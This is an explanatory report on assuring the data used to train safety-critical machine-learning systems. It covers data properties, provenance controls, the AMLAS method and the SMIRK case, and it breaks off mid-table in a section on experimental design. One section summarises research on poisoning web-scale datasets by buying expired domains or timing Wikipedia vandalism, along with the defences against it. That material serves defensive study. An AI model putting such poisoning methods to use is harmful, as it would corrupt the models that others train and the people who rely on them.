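# Assuring the data used in machine learning: methods for the data-management stage and the problems they leave open

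## What must be shown about a data set

Machine learning builds software from examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label giving the right answer. The pairs form the training set, written (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ). Developers assume that some unknown function f links every x to its y, and training is the search for a function h, the model, that comes close to f. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the loss, its measured error on the training set, is small. The model is useful only if it also works on inputs outside the training set, an ability called generalisation.

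Some machine-learning models are used in cars and hospitals, where errors can hurt people, so somebody has to show beforehand that the system is safe enough. Assurance means producing the evidence for this. Engineers usually present that evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), explains that assurance is not a guarantee, and that a case needs evidence from people who tried to make the system fail as well as evidence that it works.

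Regulators have started to ask for such arguments. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk. *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises the proposal for a UN technical regulation, which calls for a documented safety case. If the car recognises road signs by machine learning, that case must also cover the data.

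### Data in place of a specification

Safety engineers normally check software against a specification, a written account of what it must do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, depends on having one. Developers refine the safety requirements into a design step by step and verify each step against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement and concluded that this approach fails for perception. Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian. Rules capture part of the category and examples have to supply the rest, which is why developers use machine learning.

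They argue that a training set cannot do the job of a specification, which covers every case that fits its terms, possibly infinitely many. A training set covers only its own members, and there is no guarantee that these resemble what the system will meet. Even a representative set may contain very few dangerous cases, because such cases are often rare. Training does not count as a check either, because the algorithm has fitted the model to those examples, so the model's agreement with them proves little.

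They also roughly estimated the loss. They calculated the share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 that still apply to a model, counting highly recommended methods double. For a model that people can interpret but that has no specification, the share is 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. For a model that has a specification but whose inner workings nobody can interpret, the shares are 0.26 and 0.97. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so the argument for them has to rely heavily on testing, and a missing specification rules out about half of the testing methods as well.

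Data replace only part of the written requirement, though. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for building the safety argument and works through the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. One written safety requirement is that the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. No written requirement describes what a stop sign looks like, in rain or half behind a branch, so the images have to supply that. To address this kind of gap, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends partial specifications where developers can write them, together with specifications and coverage measures for the training set itself.

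*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a small experiment showing how a gap in the training data can affect a model's behaviour. The experimenters trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The experimenters then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each image drove the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experimenters introduced the flaw deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such flaws arise, but it does show that people trained in machine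 learning can miss one when they examine a model's outputs.

### The data-management stage

Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, which appeared as a preprint (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) and then in *ACM Computing Surveys* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021). The survey divides the life of a machine-learning component into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The stages form a loop, since the team may go back to gather more data if a model fails verification.

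Data management starts from the requirements the model must satisfy and any findings from earlier rounds of verification, and then involves four activities.

Collection means obtaining samples. A team can gather new samples or reuse an existing data set, and the samples may come from a controlled trial or from observing an uncontrolled process, in the real world or in a simulation. Preprocessing turns each sample into one adjusted sample, for example by resizing every image to the same dimensions or adding a label by hand. Augmentation makes new samples from existing ones, usually several from each. Teams use it when collection would cost too much or raise ethical problems, or when they want the finished model to withstand particular disturbances. Analysis means examining the data to guide further collection and augmentation and to provide evidence that the resulting data set is good.

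The data-management stage produces development data and a verification set. The development data go to the team that builds the model, which trains on some and holds some back to compare versions and tune settings. (Machine-learning practitioners call this tuning "validation", but in software engineering the word means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, so it helps to check which sense a safety document uses.) The verification set is kept apart from training so that an independent team can use it to check the finished model. Paterson and colleagues add a third set, the internal test set, which the developers use to choose among candidate models. The verification data are then used only when the developers consider a model fit for release.

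Separating test data from training data is not enough, because a held-back sample from the same source has the same faults as the rest. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a text classifier, trained on a collection of newsgroup messages, that scored 94.0% on the collection's test portion and 57.3% on a separate data set about religion. A second version, trained after somebody had removed many of the words that do not generalise, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the test portion would have picked the model that did worse on the religion data.

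### Four properties

Ashmore and colleagues say that a data set should be Relevant, Complete, Balanced and Accurate. The capitals show that these ordinary words are used with particular meanings.

The requirement that data be Relevant concerns the overlap between the data and the behaviour developers want in the operational domain, meaning the inputs a model may be expected to receive in its intended use. A data set with only German road signs is not Relevant to a system for UK roads. The team in the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues has this problem because its images come from Germany. The remedy is to find and remove images with signs that do not apply in the UK. This does not add British signs that Germany lacks, so the team would still have to check for those.

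Completeness concerns how samples are spread across the range of possible inputs, and whether suitable combinations of features occur. The survey gives the example of a set of animal pictures in which the type of animal is correlated with the background, citing the wolf-and-husky experiment. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions that could impair their detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. They require samples of every viable combination. Their imagined team analyses its images, finds too few with heavy rain and makes up the shortfall with synthetic ones.

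Balance concerns the distribution of features within the data set and, for classifiers, mainly the number of samples in each class. If 99 of every 100 scans are healthy, a model that labels every scan healthy is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses every unhealthy one.

The accuracy property covers measurement errors and similar problems, such as sensor errors and mistakes by the people who label the data. Some labels are also inherently uncertain. For example, a person walking astride a bicycle might be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The property also covers faults in the software that collects and processes the data, and mix-ups between versions of a data set.

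Newcomers most easily confuse Balanced with Complete. Both describe how samples are distributed, but Balanced is an internal view, in which the data set is an abstract object for a general-purpose algorithm to learn from. An analyst can count the samples in each class without knowing what the system is for. Complete is an external view, which compares the data with the world in which the system will work, so an analyst cannot judge it from the data set alone. Ten thousand pictures of each road sign, all taken at noon in dry weather, would be Balanced by class but badly incomplete. Similarly, having ten photographs of each animal in the wolf example would not have prevented the problem caused by the snow.

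Balancing a data set can also make it less representative of the world it is meant to describe. The stop-sign team wants equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. It has too few wildlife warnings, so it merges them into one class, and too many speed-limit signs, so it discards some. The classes are now equal in size, but their proportions don't match those of the signs on British roads, and the model can no longer tell a deer warning from any other wildlife warning. This may be harmless, depending on what the car does with each sign, but class counts alone can't show whether it is.

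The four properties do not apply to every data set in the same way. In their practical guidance, *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask developers to generate verification data that also have the desired properties. Paterson and colleagues, however, say that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and should favour realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The second rule seems better for finding faults, but the error rate on a deliberately difficult set is not an estimate of the error rate on an ordinary drive.

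### Four input spaces

A data set can be complete only relative to some set of inputs, and Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four such sets.

The input domain is everything that the model can accept. In their 2019 preprint, Ashmore and colleagues write it as I and give the example of greyscale images 256 pixels square, in which each pixel takes one of 256 values. The number of different possible images has nearly 158,000 digits. No data set could cover them all, and there would be little sense in trying, because almost all of them would look like static.

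The operational domain, O, is the part of I that the model may be expected to receive in its intended use. Ashmore and colleagues expect O to be a far thinner set than I (mathematically, a manifold of much lower dimension). Engineers work out what belongs in O partly from the operational design domain (ODD), a document that specifies the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) provides a taxonomy and a format for writing an ODD. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to state the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users.

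The operational design domain (ODD) and the operational domain are different kinds of thing, despite their similar names. The ODD consists of phrases like "heavy rain", while the operational domain consists of arrays of pixels. Translating the phrases into pixels takes judgement, and the ODD may itself be incomplete.

The failure domain, F, holds the inputs that the model may receive when something else in the system has failed. A cracked camera lens belongs to this domain because part of the system is broken, whereas a fly on the lens belongs to the operational domain because it comes from the environment. The two might look much alike in an image, but people who know the environment can list flies, mud and low sun, while engineers find cracked lenses by systematically studying the system's architecture. From the same study, they can also identify inputs to exclude from F. For example, if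 the system withholds images from any camera that has failed its built-in test, the model never receives those images.

The adversarial domain, A, contains the inputs the model may receive under attack. These include adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong classification, and inputs crafted to cause other problems, such as a numerical error. Developers can test a model against known attacks, but not against attacks nobody has thought of yet. In the journal version, Ashmore and colleagues add that the four spaces overlap, so the scheme is more useful as a set of prompts than as a way to sort inputs into separate categories.

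### Eleven open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues review methods for data management but also list eleven problems that they regard as unsolved. The list is the same in 2019 and 2021. The problems keep their original codes, with explanations written for this report.

| Code | Challenge | Property | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM01 | Detecting backdoors | Relevant | Finding samples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave on a chosen signal |
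| DM02 | Justifying synthetic data | Relevant | Showing that artificial samples resemble real use and not the quirks of a simulator |
| DM03 | Detecting and correcting data leakage | Relevant | Finding and removing information that the model will not have in service |
| DM04 | Measuring completeness: operational domain | Complete | Saying how much of what the system will meet is in the data |
| DM05 | Sampling the failure domain | Complete | Producing, in a way others can check, the inputs that a broken part would cause |
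| DM06 | Measuring completeness: adversarial domain | Complete | Saying how much of what an attacker might send is in the data |
| DM07 | Finding small disjuncts | Balanced | Locating small, isolated pockets of inputs that all belong to one class |
| DM08 | Understanding feature imbalance | Balanced | Knowing what happens to a model when, say, most of the people in the data are aged 20 to 40 |
| DM09 | Correcting feature imbalance | Balanced | Putting that right |
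| DM10 | Keeping human work consistent | Accurate | Getting many collectors and labellers to treat the same case the same way |
| DM11 | Verifying complex simulations | Accurate | Showing that an elaborate simulator is correct |

Ashmore and colleagues consider only DM08 to be related to the core process of learning a model. The other ten concern where data come from and what they stand for, which they think research has neglected. One reason, which they suggest when noting how few methods address accuracy, is that researchers commonly use ready-made public data sets and so do not have to collect or curate data themselves. They do not rank the eleven because, they say, the order of importance depends on where the system will operate. For example, a hospital that labels its own scans may worry most about DM10, while a firm that downloads images from people it does not know may worry most about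 DM01.

### Which evidence should count

A developer who needs to certify a system cannot wait for eleven research problems to be solved, so the safety argument has to rest on evidence that people can obtain. The main approaches to data assurance differ on which evidence about a data set should count in that argument. One kind of evidence covers where the data came from and how people handled them. Another comes from a plan, written before collection, that justifies each choice of conditions. A third comes from exploratory analysis of the finished data, and a fourth from comparing the data with a list of the situations that the system will face.

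The wolf photographs show how much the choice matters. Faultless records from an honest photographer would not have removed the link between animal and background. A plan to photograph each animal against each background would have prevented it. An analyst could have found it afterwards if somebody had recorded the background, and a list of situations would have exposed it if the list included "husky in snow". If an attacker had instead added a few doctored pictures to a well-planned set, the plan would still have looked perfect, and the photographer's records might have been the only evidence of the attack.

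Ashmore and colleagues recommend several kinds of method without favouring one kind. Their table of recommended methods has 18 entries, including trusted sources with guarantees of integrity in transit, documented processes, experimental design, exploratory data analysis and situation coverage (the share of a defined set of situations that the data include). The table marks which of the four properties each method supports, fully or in part. It gives no weights, so it does not help an assessor whose methods disagree about the same data set.

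*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes judging the credibility of evidence by its independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. These qualities can conflict. For example, last month's driving logs are recent and represent ordinary use well, but they may not include a child running out from behind a bus. A staged collection can include a hundred such events, but it would not represent ordinary driving.

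## The case for trusting the source and the process

Nobody can confirm that a data set describes the world correctly by examining the data alone. Suppose specialists at one clinic diagnose every patient correctly while staff at another clinic guess. In principle, the two clinics could produce identical tables, and any analysis would give the same results for both. Only someone who knew how each clinic worked could say which table to trust. This is the best reason for basing assurance on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them.

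Ordinary data preparation creates a milder version of the problem. Reported rates of missing values in clinical data range from 30% to 80%, according to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York. They describe a team that estimates missing blood pressures from patients' ages. The column then looks complete, and an analyst who receives only the final table may not know which pressures a nurse measured and which a formula supplied. The team could prevent this with a one-line log entry identifying the estimated values.

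Deliberate changes are harder to see because the person who makes them wants to hide them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that attackers on carefully curated data sets often try to alter samples in ways that human annotators cannot notice. Software that searches for poisoned samples may help, but it has to detect changes designed to escape notice. A record showing that nobody has changed the file since a trusted person made it removes the need for that search.

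Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, object to justifying a data set after the fact, which they say happens when developers assemble data hastily or because the data happen to be available. People then have to guess at the data's history from the data themselves, or from the faults of a model trained on them. An ingenious team could find a reason for almost any feature of a finished data set. A reason written down before collection is better evidence, because the team could not have fitted it to the result.

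### Controls from the source onwards

The first control is the choice of source. A team that reuses somebody else's data should explain in writing why the data suit the new purpose. The AMLAS guidance illustrates this with JAAD, a public set of pedestrian videos. JAAD has extensive labels and shows people in many poses, but it covers few types of road crossing, so a team would have to explain why those are enough for the place where its car will drive. Using several sources also helps. For example, a team that trains an earthquake detector on readings from several sensors and places may notice when one sensor drifts.

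Once the team has chosen its data, it needs to know whether the data change. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that string. The publisher computes h = H(x) for the original file x and publishes h. A user who later downloads a file x′ computes H(x′) and rejects the file if H(x′) differs from h.

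A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents were correct. Suppose a hospital's label file lists scan 17 as healthy, and an engineer computes the file's hash and stores it somewhere else. If somebody later changes "healthy" to "tumour", the hash will no longer match, so the engineer will know that the file has changed, though not who changed it or where. But if the label was already wrong when the engineer hashed the file, because a radiologist had missed a tumour, the hash will still match.

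A hash also fails if an attacker can replace it together with the file. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. The signature identifies the source but does not make it reliable, because a careless publisher can validly sign bad data.

Data sets also change for good reasons, so teams need version control, a system that keeps every version and records who changed what. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that car developers call the data flywheel. Engineers find wrong predictions or wrong labels in the running system, send those samples back for relabelling, retrain the model and release it again. After a few rounds the data differ from the validated set, and without version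 numbers nobody can tell which version of the data a test result applies to. Hutchinson and colleagues complained in 2020 that machine-learning data usually had no version control.

Access control limits who can change the data and who can see them. Limiting who can see them matters more in machine learning than in most software. The AMLAS guidance requires that developers know nothing about the contents of the verification data. If they learn that the model fails on one particular image, they can train a version that handles that image but still fails on others like it, which would improve the verification result without making the car safer.

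The remaining control is a written account of how people collected and prepared the data. Hutchinson and colleagues borrow five documents from software engineering. A requirements specification states what the data are for and what properties they need. A design document explains how the team will meet those requirements and the trade-offs involved. An implementation diary records what the collectors did and what went wrong. A testing report covers whether the data meet the requirements and are safe to use, and a maintenance plan explains how to find and fix errors and stale data. The diary is probably the hardest to reconstruct later, because people forget incidents such as a camera slipping during collection.

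### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS makes such records part of a safety argument. The third of its six stages covers data. The team starts that stage with safety requirements for the model, such as locating every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, and works through four activities.

The process begins with data requirements, which specify the characteristics the data must have if a model trained on it is to meet the safety requirements. They cover the four properties from the York survey. For a car's object detector, a relevance requirement might be that every image comes from a camera position like the one on the finished vehicle, which excludes aerial views. The team also writes a justification report, in which it argues, usually from expert review and statistical analysis, that data meeting these requirements would be sufficient.

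The team then produces the development, internal test and verification data and keeps a data generation log. Many data sets could meet the same requirements, so the team must use the log to explain the decisions that led to this one. If engineers recorded video from an experimental variant of the vehicle, they note that in the log and give their reason for thinking the difference does not affect the images. If they used a simulator, they record the settings so that others can repeat the run.

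The team then validates the data by checking it against the requirements and recording the results, including every shortfall. Under the AMLAS guidance, a shortfall can be acceptable if the team gives a clear rationale, for example that developers cannot reasonably film a small child crossing in front of a fast car. The guidance sets no threshold for an adequate rationale, so the decision is largely left to the assessor.

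The last activity assembles these documents into an argument. The top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and two further claims support it:

- The data requirements are sufficient. The evidence is the justification report.
- The data meet those requirements. The evidence is the validation results, property by property, for all three data sets, read in the light of the generation log.

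The argument must show that the data requirements are adequate and that the data meet them, because data can perfectly satisfy weak requirements and still be useless. The team must also justify its choice of properties, since four may not be enough. AMLAS requires only that the data make a safe model possible, not that they guarantee one.

### A worked example: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a complete system and published everything. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a trained model checks whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it does. The team, from Swedish research institutes and companies, kept the operational design domain as small as it could: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h,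 no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the team wrote 20 data requirements, most of them adapted from earlier work on pedestrian detection.

| Property | What SMIRK's data requirements demand |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Images of a road from a vehicle; the same image format as the car's sensors; the same sensor position; a road environment within the design domain; a single pedestrian in any image that has one; only types of pedestrian that may appear there; only other objects that may appear there |
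| Complete | The full range of environmental factors in the domain; all its types of pedestrian; paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h; every angle of an upright pedestrian; distances from 10 to 100 metres; different levels of occlusion; the effects of known system failures |
| Balanced | Fair representation by gender; fair representation by age; examples both with and without pedestrians |
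| Accurate | Boxes that enclose the whole pedestrian; boxes no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest that would do so; a correct label on every pedestrian |

The generation log is unusually exact because scripts produced all the data. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. It added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, objects for which the car should not brake. Anyone with the simulator can rerun the scripts and get the same images.

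To validate the data, the team reviewed the scripts, inspected a sample of images by hand and wrote automatic tests. Some tests check simple facts, such as the size of each image. Others compare distributions, so that a batch of night-time pictures would stand out by its colours. The team also compared its pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57% of pedestrians killed by vehicles but 50% of those in SMIRK, because the team raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5%.

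Because all this is public, an outsider can check the log against the requirements and find a small discrepancy. The requirements cover pedestrian speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. The log lists speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still and the fastest moves at 14.4 km/h. Borg and colleagues support their claim to have met the requirement with the variety of box shapes in the data, which indicates a range of arm and leg positions but cannot show that anybody stood still. Nobody could have found this discrepancy from a statement that the data were "sufficiently varied".

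A larger gap is that the training data included no children. The requirements ask for every type of pedestrian in the domain, but the team kept each human figure in only one of the three data sets so that the model would be tested on unfamiliar people. The only child figure went into the verification data, and the model trained on three adults. It still found 99.4% of the child images within 80 metres. The gap was visible in the log, but only testing could show that it did little harm, at least in a simulator where one figure represented all children.

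The same simulator weakens the evidence on accuracy and on negative examples. Borg and colleagues largely took the accuracy of the labels for granted, because the simulator sets each pedestrian's position. Their negative examples had little variety, because things found on real roads, such as prams, statues and billboards, appear in the simulator only if somebody adds them.

### When a public source changes

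SMIRK's developers made their own data, but many others download theirs. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the largest public image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. The images can therefore change while the list stays the same. A website may replace an image, or its owner may let the domain name lapse, after which someone else can acquire it.

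Carlini and colleagues measured how much of such collections an outsider could control. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million pictures. According to their table, the share for $1,000 ranges from at least 0.01% in several recent collections to at least 0.61% in an older set of faces. Their text gives 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten sets they studied. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year.

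Even these small shares matter, because a model can learn from very few examples. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image in the intended way in 60% of trials. They also found that a real attacker could have tampered with more than 800 downloads of the ten collections. They altered no public data, and they found no signs in the two collections they searched that anyone else had used this weakness.

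The obvious remedy is to publish hashes and check them when the data is downloaded. Two older face collections already published hashes, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them. After the researchers reported the problem, six collections added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added hash checking as an option in the most widely used download tool.

A strict hash check can discard harmless pictures, because a website that resizes or recompresses a picture changes its hash just as an attacker does. One collection listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep many of these pictures, but an attacker can craft a picture to match it.

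Sources that publish whole snapshots have a different weakness. Wikipedia's moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when the software copied it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, though they expect account blocks and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. A hash would not help, because it would match the vandalised text, but a delay would. If Wikipedia held each snapshot back for a day and applied its trusted moderators' corrections, it would catch about 90% of the bad edits. A five-minute wait would catch 50%.

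Governments have since issued advice on such risks. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* (2025). Agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the three areas of risk the guidance covers: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system meets in use gradually become different from the data it learned from. The recommendations include digitally signing trusted revisions, tracking provenance and using trusted infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

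CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice, which is voluntary. Signatures and provenance records are well suited to the first two risks but do little about drift, in which the stored data stay the same while the world changes.

### The people who label the data

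Most supervised learning depends on human labellers, and they disagree, sometimes because the case is hard, as with a faint shadow on a scan, but often because nobody has written down the rule. If a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, one labeller draws a box around the visible half and another draws it around where the whole body must be. Both choices are sensible, but mixing them makes the training data inconsistent about where people stand. The AMLAS guidance suggests settling such questions in the data requirements, for example by having labellers record each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway.

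The simplest measure of consistency is the share of samples on which two labellers agree. It flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors each look at 1,000 scans and each mark 50 as diseased, but they agree on only 20 of those. They also agree on 920 healthy scans, so their raw agreement is 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

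κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94. The expected agreement pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, because two people who each marked 5% of the scans at random would agree that often. Kappa is therefore 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This describes the two doctors much better than 0.94 does, because they disagree about most of the scans that either of them calls diseased.

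The usual measure for comparing boxes drawn on images is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Borg and colleagues used it to compare the model's boxes with the simulator's and required a score of at least 0.5. One of the model's failures scored 0.3, but they call the simulator's box questionable. It was much larger than the visible part of the pedestrian, probably because of a single stray pixel below the arm. Software drew that box, so a rule can produce a poor label even when it is applied consistently.

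Human labellers can also agree and still be wrong, as when three people follow the same mistaken instructions. How they reach agreement matters too. The AMLAS guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same three had settled by adjudication, the same model made 30% fewer errors. Some of that gain may come from more accurate scoring, because a model's measured errors depend on the labels used to score it. Either way, the final labels alone would not show which procedure the specialists had followed.

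Developers now give much of the labelling to other models. Abbaspour and colleagues describe platforms that use large pretrained models to outline objects in images and video, which they say reduces manual effort and makes labels more consistent. Experts still check difficult scenes, such as those in bad weather. This automation removes disagreement between labellers, but a single systematic mistake can spread through millions of frames while the agreement figures remain high.

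### Standards and the law

Standards increasingly call for this kind of record, though mostly in general terms. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm present a framework aligned with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The framework follows a data set through collection, annotation, curation and maintenance, and links each safety requirement to a measurable property of the data and to evidence that the data have it. They built it because they found that existing standards give only high-level guidance. A company that wants to follow the specification therefore has to set most of its own numerical targets.

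The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for all analytics and machine learning, including uses that don't affect safety. According to BSI, one part gives the people who run an organisation a framework for directing and overseeing data quality, with controls throughout the life of the data, and leaves specific management and process requirements to parts 3 and 4. An organisation could follow this part closely and still not know whether its data, such as images of pedestrians, was good.

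Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must manage how they collect data, where the data come from and how people label and clean them. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. A provider that claims it could not have reduced errors further will need records to prove it. The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

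### Good records of poor data

The main objection is that a team can follow every step, sign every file and still end up with poor data. An example in the AMLAS guidance supports this objection to its own approach. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported impressive accuracy for a model that predicts acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Hashes would have protected those data perfectly, and a log could have described their collection without error, but there was no requirement that the data represent women.

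The records are often weak too. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, scored the documentation of 25 data sets from a leading machine-learning conference against principles that archivists and data curators use. They found that machine-learning researchers struggle to apply these principles, partly because the two fields use the same words with different meanings, and that it was unclear how much documentation the creators of a data set should have to provide. Sometimes people leave information out on purpose. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's industrial partners did not want their names anywhere that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what.

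Defenders of process evidence can accept all of this. Hutchinson and colleagues call good engineering practice necessary but not sufficient for accountability. AMLAS requires the team to test the data as well as document it. Records also make mistakes easier to find. Somebody could calculate the 93.6% figure only because the data included each patient's sex, and SMIRK's missing speeds are visible because the team published its scripts.

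This reply works for mistakes that a reader can recognise by comparing the data with a requirement, but it is weaker when nobody thought of the requirement. An assessor who checked the kidney data only against the developers' list would have had no reason to object. The claim that the requirements are sufficient therefore needs the most scrutiny. In the kidney case, that meant asking a doctor which people would use the model, and on which patients.

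## The case for planning the data by experimental design

Most collections of driving images record whatever happened in front of the camera. Suppose a firm has a year of dashcam video in which fog appeared only at dawn. Its road-sign reader makes more mistakes on the foggy images, and the engineers want to know why. Fog blurs the signs and dim light makes the images noisy, but the two always came together, so no analysis of the video can separate their effects. The video also contains no road signs filmed in fog at noon, so nobody knows how well the model would read them. A team that plans its collection can film in fog at noon and in clear weather at dawn.

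A plan also supports the safety argument, because it records before filming why the data set will have, for example, 400 images of wet signs at dusk. Downloaded images come with no such explanation. For controlled trials, Ashmore and colleagues require an experimental plan that justifies the chosen feature values. An assessor can read the plan before anyone pays for filming and object that it leaves out snow. The plan also provides a definite list to support the claim that the data requirements are sufficient, which is the hardest part of a process-based argument to check.

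### Factorial designs and their fractions

The methods come from farming. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, where yields depended on each plot's soil as well as the treatment. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was what he later called his first attempt to set out rational principles for field trials. He wanted trials to be more precise and to give a valid estimate of their own error.

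An experimental design is a list of runs. Each run sets every condition of interest, called a factor, to one of a few chosen values, called levels. A full factorial design contains every combination of levels, so it can reveal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a system that reads road signs might work in daytime rain and on dry nights but fail on rainy nights, when headlights glare off the wet road. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, warn that people who change one factor at a time can be misled when interactions are strong, because they may never try the combination that matters.

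Full designs soon become too large as the number of factors grows. With n factors at three levels there are 3ⁿ combinations, so ten factors give 59,049. *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements* (Finney, 1943) introduced designs that use only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. The National Bureau of Standards' catalogue *Fractional Factorial Experiment Designs for Factors at Three Levels* includes a design for ten factors in 243 runs.

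A fractional design gives less information than a full one. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, an article from 1946, explains that every effect in a fractional design has one or more aliases, which are other effects that would change the results in the same way. Experimenters cannot tell from the results which of these effects is responsible. The National Bureau of Standards chose its fractions so that the effect of a single factor is aliased only with interactions of three or more factors, which it says experimenters can often neglect.

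*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applies the method to training small language models. The experimenters had five optional ingredients, G, M, S, E and H, each either on (+1) or off (−1). They trained the 16 of the 32 possible configurations in which the five values multiply to +1, which means that an odd number of ingredients is on. To estimate the effect of G, they subtracted the average loss of the eight configurations without G from the average loss of the eight with it. Each of the other ingredients is on equally often in both groups, so their separate effects cancel. The design also separates the effect of every pair, but it cannot distinguish the joint effect of G and M, for example, from the three-way interaction of S, E and H.

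### Nine runs for a road-sign reader

Suppose a team wants to film road signs under four factors, each at three levels. The light is day, dusk or night, the weather is dry, rain or fog, the distance is 20, 50 or 80 metres, and the sign is clean, faded or partly hidden. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The team can afford nine:

| Run | Light | Weather | Distance | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | 20 m | Clean |
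| 2 | Day | Rain | 50 m | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Day | Fog | 80 m | Faded |
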